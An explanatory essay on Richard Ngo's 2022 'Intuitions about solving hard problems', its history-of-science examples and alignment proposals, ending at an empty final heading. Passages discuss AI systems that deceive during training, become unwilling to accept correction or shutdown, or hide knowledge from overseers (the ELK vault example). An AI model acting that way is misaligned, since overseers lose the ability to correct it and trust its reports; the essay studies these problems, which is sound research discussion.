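# Richard Ngo's "Intuitions about solving hard problems" and its lessons for alignment research

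## Ngo's claim about how hard problems are solved

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Richard Ngo's *Intuitions about solving hard problems* is a short essay on how to judge ideas for solving it. Ngo posted the essay on 25 April 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the field's informal discussion. He argues from the history of science that people who solve hard scientific problems have usually had a big insight and can usually explain why it is big. He then reviewed the alignment proposals of the day and found none with an insight big enough for the hardest form of the problem.

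Alignment researchers distinguish empirical from conceptual work. Empirical work means experimenting on existing AI systems or developing techniques for them. For example, a team might train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, then measure how often it still misleads people. Conceptual work means looking for new ideas, definitions or theories about intelligence, goals and agency. It plays an unusually large role in alignment because the systems that worried people most in 2022 did not exist yet, so nobody could experiment on them.

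Ngo worked on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, had been a research engineer at DeepMind, and had designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a discussion course for newcomers. In a March 2022 interview, Daniel Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he compared his research to bungee jumping, in which you climb as high as possible into abstraction and then drop until you touch the ground. He said theorists who reason about perfectly rational agents reminded him of someone designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He thought researchers closer to machine learning often moved the danger in a system from one place to another without removing it. He wanted to know which part of any proposal solved the problem, and the April essay generalizes that demand.

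How much insight alignment needs depends on how hard the problem is. Ngo had debated its difficulty in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Both thought it would be very hard for people to align arbitrarily capable AI, but Ngo was less pessimistic, since he expected AI systems to be doing most of the alignment work by the time such AI was possible. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to solve alignment would already be among the most dangerous kinds to run.

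### The compelling insight heuristic

Ngo claims that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight or insights behind it in an intuitively compelling way. An explanation is compelling in this sense if listeners can easily see that "this is the type of idea which, if true, would constitute a big insight", even if they aren't convinced that the idea solves the problem.

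One of his examples is Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, which Ngo mentions in half a line. In the textbook version, you wake up in a small cabin with no windows, drop a ball, and see it fall to the floor. The cabin may be standing on the Earth, or it may be far out in space with a rocket engine pushing it upward, faster and faster, so that the floor comes up to meet the ball. You can't find out which by any experiment inside the cabin. Einstein proposed that within a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects on everything. If you shine a torch across the cabin in the rocket, the floor rises while the light is in flight, so the beam lands slightly lower on the far wall. If the equivalence holds, gravity must bend light as well.

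A listener who has followed that much has little reason yet to believe it. There are no equations, and no one could work out how planets move from the idea alone. A sceptic may suspect that a sensitive enough instrument could detect a difference between the two cabins. But Ngo asks only that the listener see why the idea would matter if it were true, and even the sceptic can see that if Einstein is right, gravity is no ordinary force and even light falls.

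An idea does not pass the test just because the claimed result is large. "I have solved alignment" would be enormous if true, but it contains no insight. The listener has to hear why the solution works and recognise that reason as a major insight. An idea can also pass the test and be false. Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life would have been a great insight had it been right. The heuristic is therefore mostly useful for rejecting ideas, and its appeal is that people can apply it before anyone has checked the details.

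Ngo makes two claims in the essay, and the first can be true without the second. The first, stated in his heading, is that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights. His heuristic adds that the discoverer can convey the insight's importance. A deep idea might solve a problem but sound unimpressive when its author first explains it, and the exceptions Ngo concedes are largely of this sort.

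### Ngo's examples and the exceptions he concedes

Besides the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, Ngo cites Einstein's idea that time is relative. He then lists Malthus, Darwin, Gödel, Galileo, Newton and Shannon without saying which of their ideas he means. Most are fairly easy to guess, though the guesses go beyond his text. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Darwin saw that the resulting struggle could shape species without a designer by favoring some small inherited differences over others. Galileo argued that people on a moving Earth would not feel it move. Newton explained the falling apple and the orbiting Moon with one law, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, found a way to measure information regardless of what a message means.

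Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is a harder case. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements that nobody can prove or refute by those rules. When a commenter called sanxiyn asked what his insight had been, two people gave different answers. Algon, another commenter, said it was a coding trick. Gödel translated logical deduction into arithmetic, which was far from trivial, so that one could use a system of arithmetic to talk about that same system. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, thought the theorem boiled down to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") with provability in place of truth. Gödel built an arithmetical counterpart of "this sentence has no proof". Anyone who proved it would have proved a falsehood, so in a system that yields only truths, the sentence is true and has no proof.

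Shimi's version passes Ngo's test immediately. Algon's version, turning formulas into numbers, describes much of the work, but could well sound like bookkeeping to someone new to it. Both describe the same theorem, so whether a breakthrough passes can depend on who chooses the sentence describing it. Algon also mentioned Gödel's compactness theorem, and admitted proving it without knowing what Gödel's key insight was.

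Ngo's own best counterexample is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. Ngo thinks that even after Turing had explained the whole construction, a listener could reasonably have wondered whether it was interesting or just a complicated mess. The doubt would have been especially reasonable before Turing had worked out how to run a serious algorithm on the machine, such as factoring a number into primes, or proved anything about universal machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine.

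Ngo offers two more cases with less confidence. Quantum mechanics grew out of quantization, the assumption that energy comes in packets of fixed size, which physicists at first regarded as a hack to make the equations work. In formal logic, which uses explicit rules to manipulate reasoning written as symbols, he is not sure anyone could have grasped a big insight before seeing the formalisms in action.

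Ngo doesn't explain how he chose the seven names or the three exceptions, so their numbers are poor evidence of how often the rule holds. In all three exceptions, people had to use a formalism before they could see how useful it was. The heuristic is therefore probably least reliable for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational decisions are, because researchers in that field are often looking for a new formalism.

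Ngo had also encountered a hard-to-explain idea in Yudkowsky's views. He told Filan that these views rest on a few deep abstractions that fit together, and that listeners keep picking up the particular point Yudkowsky is making but missing the whole. Yudkowsky had conceded in the debate that he was unable to explain some of this. Rather than dismissing the views, Ngo compared them to a scientific theory at the stage when its author can only hint at how its parts connect.

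### Aaronson's filter for false proofs

Ngo's other support comes from a blog post on theoretical computer science, Scott Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, from August 2010. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. A standard example, from Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, is the salesman who has to visit n cities within a mileage limit. Checking a route only requires adding up the miles, but finding one takes more than 2ⁿ steps with the fastest methods the article describes, or about 10³⁰ for 100 cities. By comparison, multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 steps.

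P≠NP is the statement that, for some problems, an answer can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe it. Proving it would require ruling out every fast algorithm, including the ones nobody has thought of. The question was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

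A proof of more than 100 pages by Vinay Deolalikar, a published scientist at HP Labs, appeared online on 6 August 2010, according to Scientific American's *Million-dollar problem cracked?*. Stephen Cook, who had first formulated the question, called it a relatively serious claim. Deolalikar worked with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of setting many variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions. When the conditions are random and nearly numerous enough to rule out every solution, the possible solutions form an intricate statistical pattern that physicists had studied. Deolalikar used finite model theory, a branch of logic, to argue that fast algorithms are too limited to produce such a pattern.

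Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, praised the paper's writing and some of its ideas, admitted that he had not studied it in detail, and promised to add $200,000 of his own to the million-dollar prize if Deolalikar won it, but never had to pay. Cris Moore pointed to an easy problem with a similarly complex structure. Neil Immerman, a leading expert on finite model theory, found two flaws in the part of the argument that used it, which Lipton (2010) published on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?*. Terence Tao then found another error, and the researchers following the discussion concluded that the approach would yield little of substance.

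Readers wanted to know how Aaronson had been so sure so early. There was also a practical problem, since a dozen or so leading researchers had dropped their other projects for a week, and they could hardly do that several times a year. His list is meant to help people decide whether a claimed proof is worth reading at all, without looking at the author's credentials. In short form, the warning signs are:

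1. The author has no ready explanation of why the argument fails for close relatives of the hard problems that computers can solve quickly.
2. The proof does not reckon with all the techniques that computer scientists already have for building fast algorithms.
3. The paper contains no weaker new results along the way.
4. The proof does not yield, as special cases, the limits on computation that others have already established.
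5. The paper lacks the usual structure of lemmas, theorems and proofs.
6. There is no coherent overview of how and why the proof gets past the barriers that stopped earlier attempts.
7. The argument turns on fine points of descriptive complexity, a field of logic in which small slips have large consequences.
8. The first draft already has the author musing on the meaning of the achievement and thanking everyone who made it possible.

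Ngo cites signs 6 and 1. Aaronson was fairly sure that sign 1 had refuted every attempt he had seen. It tests a proof by comparing 3SAT, a hard form of satisfiability, with similar problems that are easy. In 3SAT, each condition offers three ways of meeting it. In 2SAT each offers two, so ruling out one forces the other, and a computer can follow the forced moves until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. In XOR-SAT each condition fixes whether an odd or an even number of its variables is true, and a computer can solve all the conditions together, much like simultaneous equations. Both easy problems are statistically very similar to 3SAT, so an argument that 3SAT is hard because of its statistics would also imply, falsely, that XOR-SAT is hard. A correct proof must use some property that 3SAT has and the easy problems lack, and Aaronson wants the author to name it. This became the central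 difficulty for Deolalikar's proof.

The barriers in sign 6 are theorems. Suppose every computer could use an oracle, a black box that instantly answers questions of some kind. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that would work unchanged with any oracle can't settle whether P equals NP. A good overview shows where the proof departs from such arguments. Deolalikar wrote an overview, and later a synopsis, but Aaronson reread its paragraphs and still had no picture of how the proof was supposed to work, though he allowed that the fault might be his own.

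Ngo reads these two signs as a claim that a successful solution will probably contain big insights that people can clearly explain. Aaronson had offered a filter for bad proofs, and such a filter can work very well while revealing little about good proofs, because nearly all claimed proofs are wrong. Suppose that one claimed proof in 1,000 is right, and that 98% of the wrong ones and half of the right ones lack a clear overview. A reader who rejects every claim without an overview will then be correct about 99.95% of the time, but will also reject half of the correct proofs.

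Sign 1 supports Ngo's claim more strongly. A correct proof has to fail when applied to 2SAT, which has a fast algorithm, so it makes sense to ask an author which step fails. Aaronson also clearly shares the belief in big insights. He expected the problem to take a titanic advance in human knowledge, because of the barriers and the many easier results that nobody could yet prove. In the comments under his offer, he valued a proof chiefly for what people would have to learn about computation on the way.

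The signs give much less support to Ngo's remaining claim, that a discoverer can explain the insight clearly when announcing it. Gasarch found most of OpenAI's October 2026 proofs hard to read even for experts. When AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that November, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, could explain how the arguments evaded one barrier but not yet how they evaded another. Complexity theorists can at least test an explanation against 2SAT or a proven barrier, but Ngo had no such theorems for alignment and had to rely on his own judgement of what sounded big enough.

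## Ngo's verdict on the alignment proposals of 2022

Ngo listed eight candidates for an insight that might solve the hard version of the alignment problem. In that version, AI systems turn out misaligned unless someone finds a way to prevent it, and a solution has to keep working however capable they become. He gave most candidates only a few sentences and asked readers for any he had missed.

| Candidate insight | Holder, according to Ngo | Ngo's judgement |
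|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy imitation of human behaviour would avoid many disasters | Paul Christiano, in Yudkowsky's words | Somewhat compelling, but less than it used to be |
| Splitting up the supervision of complex tasks lets people oversee them better | Nobody named | Less compelling over time |
| Weight-sharing makes deception much harder | Ajeya Cotra, who explained it to him | His main reason for optimism about getting models to report what they know |
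| Uncertainty about human preferences makes an AI accept correction | Stuart Russell | Basically doesn't believe it |
| Myopic agents can be capable and have no incentive for long-term misbehaviour | Evan Hubinger | Doesn't believe it |
| Realistic generated data removes the problems that come from limited data | Michael Cohen | Interesting, but leaves the core problem unsolved |
| Developers will by default train models on bounded tasks and combine them | Eric Drexler | Dramatically underrates general intelligence |
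| Functional decision theory | Nobody named | The right level of insight, in a related field |

Ngo thought each of these might help if alignment turns out to be easy, but he thought none was powerful enough for the hard version of the problem. He planned to discuss them at more length in a later post. In September 2025, LessWrong listed five posts that mention the essay, and none of them is that follow-up.

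### Imitation, oversight and bounded tasks

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed training a model to copy the answers a person gives with help from earlier versions of the model. Each round gives the person better assistants, so the next model has better answers to copy. In Yudkowsky's summary, the proposal is attractive because many AI disasters would involve an AI doing things no human would do.

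Ngo liked this proposal less once he realised how blurry the line is between imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Two readers asked him to say more. David Krueger, an alignment researcher, asked whether his point was about what works in practice. Evan Murphy agreed that one of the papers Ngo had linked described reinforcement learning that was basically imitation, but couldn't see why the label would change how well the proposal worked. Ngo did not answer either reader in the thread. One possible answer is that imitation is reassuring only while training pushes the model to match a person. If the training in effect rewards results, the model may reach them in ways no person would.

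Cohen and Hutter have since made a more detailed case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. They then answer six opposing arguments. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and the part of the program that makes those choices in pursuit of accuracy might conclude that it could predict best after taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices would never have had any visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model it could form of its own actions is one in which they affect nothing outside the computation.

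Their argument is most convincing for systems that get their abilities from copying people. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes nearly all the competence of today's language models to such copying, but treats scheming as a far more natural default for future systems.

Ngo was doubtful about splitting up supervision because everyone already does it. For example, someone checking a long contract goes through it clause by clause. Any new insight would have to be about how to divide a task, and he saw little progress on that, except possibly in cross-examination.

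Russell proposed that an AI should serve a person's preferences without being certain what they are. If the person reaches for the off switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and lets them press it. Ngo rejected the idea for Yudkowsky's reasons, which he linked to but did not restate. Yudkowsky's usual objection is that the AI defers only while it expects to learn something from the person. Once it has learned all it can, any mistake in its method of inferring preferences remains, and the person's protests no longer change its conclusions. Ngo did praise Russell for stating the insight so clearly that the disagreement was obvious.

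Cohen's suggestion concerns systems that behave well in training but have learned the wrong goal, which shows up only in new situations. If developers could generate realistic situations without limit, they could train on those too. Generating them would require a world-model, a part of the system that predicts what happens next, separate from the part that decides what to do. Ngo thought nobody understood cognition well enough to make that separation efficiently. For example, a world-model might have to predict how a company will be doing in a year. If developers train it to predict every observation step by step, it loses the benefit of abstractions such as "sales are falling". If they train it only on whether the final forecast is right, nobody can interpret the computations in between, so nobody can use them.

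Drexler replied to Ngo's verdict on his comprehensive AI services, a framework in which many specialised systems do the work that others expect of one general AI. He said Ngo had misread the framework, which describes one way of building general intelligence rather than an alternative to it, because the services include developing new services. He remained unconvinced, despite large language models, that a society's worth of knowledge and skill had to sit in one undifferentiated mass of computation. He also said he had not offered the framework as a solution to alignment. He thought it showed that alignment problems would arise in a different setting from the one people assumed, where some would be easier and others harder. The framework therefore does not belong among the proposed solutions, but his reply does not settle the factual dispute about how much developers gain from scaling up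 a single model.

Ngo lists functional decision theory only to show how large an insight he has in mind. The theory holds that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself should therefore cooperate, since the copy will do the same. This example shows that the idea would change the theory of rational choice if it were right. It passes the compelling insight heuristic, though Ngo did not think it addressed alignment directly.

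### Myopic agents

Hubinger and Ngo had already argued about myopia. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (evhub, 2021) defined a myopic agent as one that cares only about its next action and not about the long-term consequences. Such an agent would have no reason to behave well in training just so it could act differently later.

A company would still want an AI that can plan years ahead. Hubinger's solution is for the myopic agent to imitate something that plans. His example is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who each have the same help. If asked how to run a business, the agent would try to give HCH's answer. It would have to think about the distant future to get that answer right, but its only goal would be to match the answer.

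Ngo's objection has two steps. The first is that an agent can't be competent over a long period without some thinking directed at that period. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, illustrated this in the comments on Hubinger's post. Suppose you want to be sure of reaching a shop, and one of two roads may be closed. To get there reliably, you have to act differently depending on which road is closed. A plan lasting years will meet many such obstacles, and no fixed list of moves will get past all of them. Some part of the system has to represent the distant outcome and adjust the system's actions to reach it.

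The second step is that nobody knows how to stop this kind of thinking from being goal-directed. A process that keeps adjusting actions to bring about a distant outcome already does much of what an agent with a long-term goal does.

Hubinger agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI whose plans achieve chosen, far-reaching effects must have reasoned about those effects, but he denies that this reasoning determines what the AI wants. A novelist, for example, can work out in detail how a murderer would cover his tracks while wanting only to finish the chapter.

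Ngo had asked Hubinger why training would produce an agent like the novelist. He argued that a system that learns to imitate HCH has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway, so it might more naturally end up with HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely go wrong. His full plan also needed tools for checking that a model was myopic while it was still too weak to deceive, and a training method that would keep it myopic. Ngo answered that this didn't explain why myopia would be more natural than obeying humans. Hubinger said people already knew how to build myopic optimisers if they didn't need to be competitive. Ngo asked which ones he meant and got no answer in the thread.

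Yudkowsky also expected imitations of people to be imperfect, and to become deadly when someone scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. This prediction is a problem for Cohen and Hutter's argument too.

Ngo's argument is strong against the view that short-sighted training automatically produces myopia. It is weaker against Hubinger, who had described a coherent kind of agent and admitted that he did not yet know how to get one. The objection that nobody knows how to build such an agent would also no longer apply if someone found a way.

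### ELK and the missing step

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. People watching still see a diamond, although the AI may have detected the theft.

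You could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" on cases where people know the truth. It might learn to answer from its own knowledge of the vault, or to report what someone watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the right answer in every case people can check, but they give opposite answers after the theft.

To train the first method, you would need to know what the AI's knowledge of the diamond looks like. Its internal picture of the world may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". It may instead track individual atoms, or patterns people have no word for. Ontology identification means finding which parts of that picture correspond to the concepts people use. This can be hard even if you can see the whole picture. If the AI tracks only atoms and the thief has replaced a third of them with glass, somebody still has to decide whether the diamond is there.

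Ngo spent quite a while looking for the part of the ELK agenda that would solve ontology identification. When he asked Christiano, Christiano's main reply was that the problem might be easy. Ngo was very sceptical, because he thinks generating and merging different ontologies is the hardest part of human cognition, closer to philosophy or to overturning a scientific paradigm than to normal research. He thinks a training signal for it would be particularly difficult to create. Christiano also suggested that the structure of explanations might supply an insight of the right size, but Ngo did not understand this well enough to discuss it.

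Christiano could be right about some systems. A model that learns from human writing is likely to pick up human categories, and the easy case may include many useful systems. Ngo's doubt applies more strongly to systems that have developed better categories of their own, which the hard version is about.

Ngo was nevertheless somewhat hopeful about ELK because of the weight-sharing argument. A neural network shares weights when it uses the same learned numbers in more than one place. Krueger, Johannes Treutlein and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked for an explanation of the argument or a reference. Nobody gave one in the thread, although the essay asks people to state their insights clearly and Ngo found this one the most encouraging. Treutlein thought the effect might go the other way, because sharing weights favours simple solutions, which could make the network more likely to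 contain an optimiser and so more likely to deceive. He guessed that the argument might be that shared weights leave a model less room to hide its reasoning, but he saw no reason why they couldn't encode deceptive reasoning that nobody could read.

### The adversarial argument

Ngo had to account for the fact that many of the people on his list are smart and disagree with him. He thinks they overlook a sense in which alignment is an adversarial problem. His argument comes in a few dense sentences, which amount to this:

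1. By default, optimisation that pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment.
2. The ideas behind that claim are so general and so robust that exceptions will be hard to find.
3. A researcher without an equally powerful idea to guide the search is therefore less likely to find an exception than to find a proposal whose flaw they can no longer spot.
4. So when a proposal looks sound but contains no such idea, its looking sound is weak evidence that it works.

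The second premise includes the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, which is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

The third step depends on a selection effect. Suppose there are 500 proposals, of which five would work, and reviewers find the flaw in 90% of the others. About 50 flawed proposals survive, so a surviving proposal has roughly a one in 11 chance of working. If the authors respond to criticism by adding complications until the reviewers catch only 60%, nearly 200 flawed proposals survive. The chance then falls to about one in 41, so the reader should trust the surviving proposals less, even though they look better.

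A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf under Hubinger's post, compared such complications to extra gears on a perpetual motion machine, which make the part that breaks the laws of physics harder to find without removing it. Physicists can reject the machine before they find that part because they have tested the conservation of energy for a very long time. But nobody has comparable evidence that intelligence and misalignment occur together.

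Ngo knew that his conclusion would sound wrong to people in machine learning, where trying new algorithms without much theory often produces measurable improvements. He admitted that he did not know how to persuade them, except by having them analyse each proposal until they saw that its insight was too small. That will work on someone who already partly agrees, but a person who doubts the first premise will find little in the essay to change their mind. They may reasonably ask why failing to find a flaw should count for so little.

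There are reasons to doubt Ngo's verdict. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages. The suggested explanation is that the model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training, so little data is needed to bring the behaviour out. Greater ability seems to have helped alignment here. But people can see whether the model has obeyed in these cases, and Ngo's argument is about failures they can't see.

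Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, challenged the premise more directly. Ngo had asked for missing candidates, and Pope proposed that the orthogonality thesis is wrong for learning systems that resemble brains. In his account, such a system first learns many crude stand-ins for whatever its training rewards. The circuits that encode these early values then steer later learning in ways that preserve those circuits. Similarly, people protect their present values when they refuse to try heroin because they don't want to become someone who cares only about heroin.

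If that is how learning works, developers could instil good behaviour while a system is weaker than they are and expect it to last. Pope said this would work only if developers succeed in instilling the behaviour, the circuits behind it survive as the system becomes superhuman, and those circuits still produce aligned behaviour afterwards. He also accepted the drawback that circuits that preserve themselves cannot be switched off.

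Pope's idea easily passes Ngo's test, since it would overturn one of the field's founding assumptions. Ngo called it very interesting and close to his own thinking, but did not see it as a particularly strong reason for optimism. The third condition seems the most likely to fail. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food had calories, and they still have that taste even though, with aspartame, sweetness no longer tracks calories. Pope has continued with the general approach under the name shard theory. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he estimated the chance of doom at around 5%.

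### Saying where the hard work is done

Because analysing every proposal takes so long, Ngo proposed a norm that anyone who puts forward an alignment technique should say which part of it is surprising or new enough to solve the problem even if alignment is quite difficult. If they are counting on the problem being easy, they should say so.

Ngo explained in the comments that he was thinking of newcomers, who read this research online and often put established researchers on a pedestal. He himself had spent ages thinking through Hubinger's posts on myopia, and would have known at once why he disagreed if Hubinger had stated the insight they depended on. Ngo admitted that the norm had "uncomfortable tinges of status regulation". He offered his own series on shaping safer goals as a model, which he opens by calling its techniques speculative brainstorming.

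The norm is the most useful part of the verdict, and it does not depend on the adversarial argument. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can follow it by writing one extra sentence. Shimi, who disputes the heuristic, strongly supported the norm. Drexler objected that in engineering there may be no single part that solves the hard problem.

A follow-up post on LessWrong turned the demand into an exercise, asking for a new alignment insight, a paragraph or two long, that might come from a textbook of the future. The idea of the textbook comes from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, where Yudkowsky imagines one from a hundred years ahead that contains all the simple ideas that really work. The follow-up also gives a reason for judging proposals by such surface features. If people get only one attempt at aligning a very powerful AI, they can't study a failure to learn what was wrong in the details.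 The post acknowledges, however, that a line of research with no such insight yet might still lead to one.

One reader replied with a proposal for AI systems that plan partly by searching through explicit descriptions of possible futures and partly through a learned sense of which situations are promising. The reader wanted as much of the planning as possible to happen in the explicit search.

Pope also replied, and questioned whether the missing idea had to be big. He compared alignment to the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. People had proposed elaborate explanations until Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord showed that the puzzle mostly disappears once you account for the uncertainty in the original calculation's numbers. If alignment rests on a similar mistake, the solution might be to correct an assumption, which could look too simple to count as an insight.

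## Do breakthroughs look like insights at the time?

Ngo's verdict depends on his ability to recognise a big insight when he hears one. In the comments on Ngo's essay, Adam Shimi objected that the ideas behind great discoveries often didn't sound big, or even right, when they were new. He had made the same case earlier in April 2022 in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a post he wrote as part of his work at Conjecture, an alignment company.

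### Productive mistakes

A productive mistake, in Shimi's sense, is an idea that is wrong or insufficient but yields a piece of the eventual solution. The term comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him but found good mistakes hard to make. Andrew Wiles later used the conjecture named after the two men to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

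Ngo gives several examples of breakthroughs that did not look like insights at the time. Copernicus's Sun-centred system did not at first predict the planets' positions as well as Ptolemy's. Computer science came out of a dry debate about the foundations of mathematics. Einstein built on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism, and made productive mistakes of his own.

Shimi predicts from these cases that if you go back far enough along the path to almost any great solution, you will find a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea. A researcher who pursued only ideas that passed Ngo's test would have dropped that step and never reached the solution. Shimi called this an empirical claim about the history of science and asked for counterexamples.

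He also thought that an idea often becomes more compelling once people work within the framework it leads to. His example comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's account of Galileo. Galileo's opponents argued that if the Earth moved, a stone dropped from a tower would land away from the tower's base. Galileo answered that the stone shares the Earth's motion. That is obvious to a modern reader, but a contemporary could have complained that he was rescuing his theory by redefining rest and motion. The example is weaker than it looks, because Ngo's test requires only that someone who thought Galileo was cheating could still have seen that his new definitions, if right, would remove a main argument against a moving Earth, and such a person could have seen that.

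Shimi also accused Ngo of using a double standard: Ngo imagined Turing's machine before Turing had done anything with it, but seemed to judge Darwin and Einstein by their mature theories. Ngo denied this, saying that their insights had also needed months or years of further work, and decades in Darwin's case. Shimi thought this put Darwin in the same position as Turing, and suspected that hindsight made the original idea look cleaner than it was.

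Neither man would have bet on any alignment proposal of the time. Shimi disagreed with every solution suggested for ELK, but he wanted more work on it because it had pushed people to explain exactly why the solutions failed. Ngo replied that he was also a fan of productive mistakes and would think about how to rephrase his essay. He suspected that listeners couldn't tell whether a researcher was claiming an insight big enough to solve alignment or had very little traction and was following the best direction available. He would be pretty happy if the essay only led people to say they had meant the more modest claim all along. Shimi agreed with this version of the argument.

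The commenter carboniferous_umbraculum took a position between them, arguing that research usually needs productive mistakes, but that once someone announces a breakthrough, it is worth looking for a compelling explanation. The commenter thought people should be sceptical if the result seems to emerge from a lot of partial work and nobody can explain it even afterwards.

The exchange becomes easier to judge if the heuristic is split into separate claims:

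| Claim | Ngo | Shimi | carboniferous_umbraculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can explain why a finished breakthrough matters | Usually | Yes | Usually, and distrusts a breakthrough nobody can explain |
| People can recognise an idea's importance early | Often, with Turing as an exception | Often not | Takes no general view, but doubts that Ngo's comparison of Turing with Einstein is fair |
| Only directions that pass the test deserve pursuit | No | No | No |

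Nobody in the exchange defends the strict rule about what to pursue. Ngo recommends agent foundations as one place to look for insights, and says he would be excited to see people try directions he hasn't listed. The remaining dispute is about whether people recognize breakthroughs as insights early on, which is a question about what they thought at particular dates.

### Four discoveries, with dates

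In 1907, Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel their own weight. He published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a review article soon afterwards, and by then he had also inferred that gravity bends light. In 1911 he calculated how far the Sun should deflect starlight, but got about half the right value because he did not yet know that gravity curves space. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published incorrect equations for gravity. He found the right ones in November 1915.

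At least one contemporary, the astronomer Erwin Freundlich, saw the importance of the idea during those eight years. He travelled to Crimea to test the prediction during the eclipse of August 1914, but the Russians interned him when war broke out. Max Planck reportedly warned Einstein that he would not succeed, and that nobody would believe him if he did. Planck could doubt that the theory would work and still see how much it would change. Einstein's case therefore fits both Ngo's claim about the starting idea and Shimi's claim about the wrong steps that followed it.

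Darwin read Malthus in September 1838 and soon had the core of natural selection. He wrote a short sketch of the theory in 1842 and a long essay in 1844. He left instructions for his wife to publish the essay if he died, so he clearly knew how much it mattered. When T. H. Huxley understood the idea, he thought he had been extremely stupid not to have come up with it himself, which is about the best result Ngo's test could have.

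Other people did not recognise the importance of natural selection at first. Patrick Matthew had described it in 1831, in the appendix to a book on timber for warships, and hardly anyone noticed. In July 1858 the Linnean Society in London heard papers by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the same idea independently. The society's president later remarked that the year had brought no discovery that revolutionises a science. The theory became famous only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859, which presented evidence he had gathered over 20 years.

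Planck's quantum is the best example for Shimi's view. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted measurements of the radiation from hot bodies. That December he derived it by dividing energy into elements of a fixed size for each frequency, a step he later called an act of desperation. Physicists used the formula and mostly ignored the assumption behind it. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck had not meant that energy comes in packets, though other historians disagree. Einstein applied the idea to light in 1905. When Planck and three colleagues recommended Einstein to the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked it not to hold that speculation against him.

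Turing's work supports the heuristic better than Ngo thought when he offered it as a counterexample. The 1936 paper already contained the universal machine and a proof that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic, so its readers didn't have to judge a bare formalism. Turing justified the machine by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church, who had reached the same result slightly earlier by another method, wrote in 1937 that Turing's definition had an immediately evident match with the ordinary idea of calculation. Turing's definition also convinced Gödel, who had found Church's unsatisfactory. Few others were interested at first, and in early 1937 Turing reported only two requests for copies.

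A few people recognised these breakthroughs early, usually those who already knew the problem well, though recognition of Planck's quantum took years. This gives some support to Ngo's trust in expert judgement, but it also suggests that an expert's failure to be impressed is not strong evidence against an idea.

All four ideas succeeded, and without failures to compare them with, nobody can say whether an unimpressive idea has a one in 10 chance of mattering or one in 10,000. A commenter under Conjecture's post accepted that many great ideas had first looked like garbage, but bet that a lot of garbage had too. The commenter asked whether those great ideas had shared some quality that people could have recognised at the time.

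The same commenter pointed out that historians count an idea as productive if it helped with anything, while alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. For example, Lord Kelvin proposed in 1867 that atoms were knotted rings of swirling ether and that each element was a different knot. The idea was false, and its lasting benefit was that it led mathematicians to catalogue knots, which did nothing to explain the elements.

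### The AI proofs of 2026

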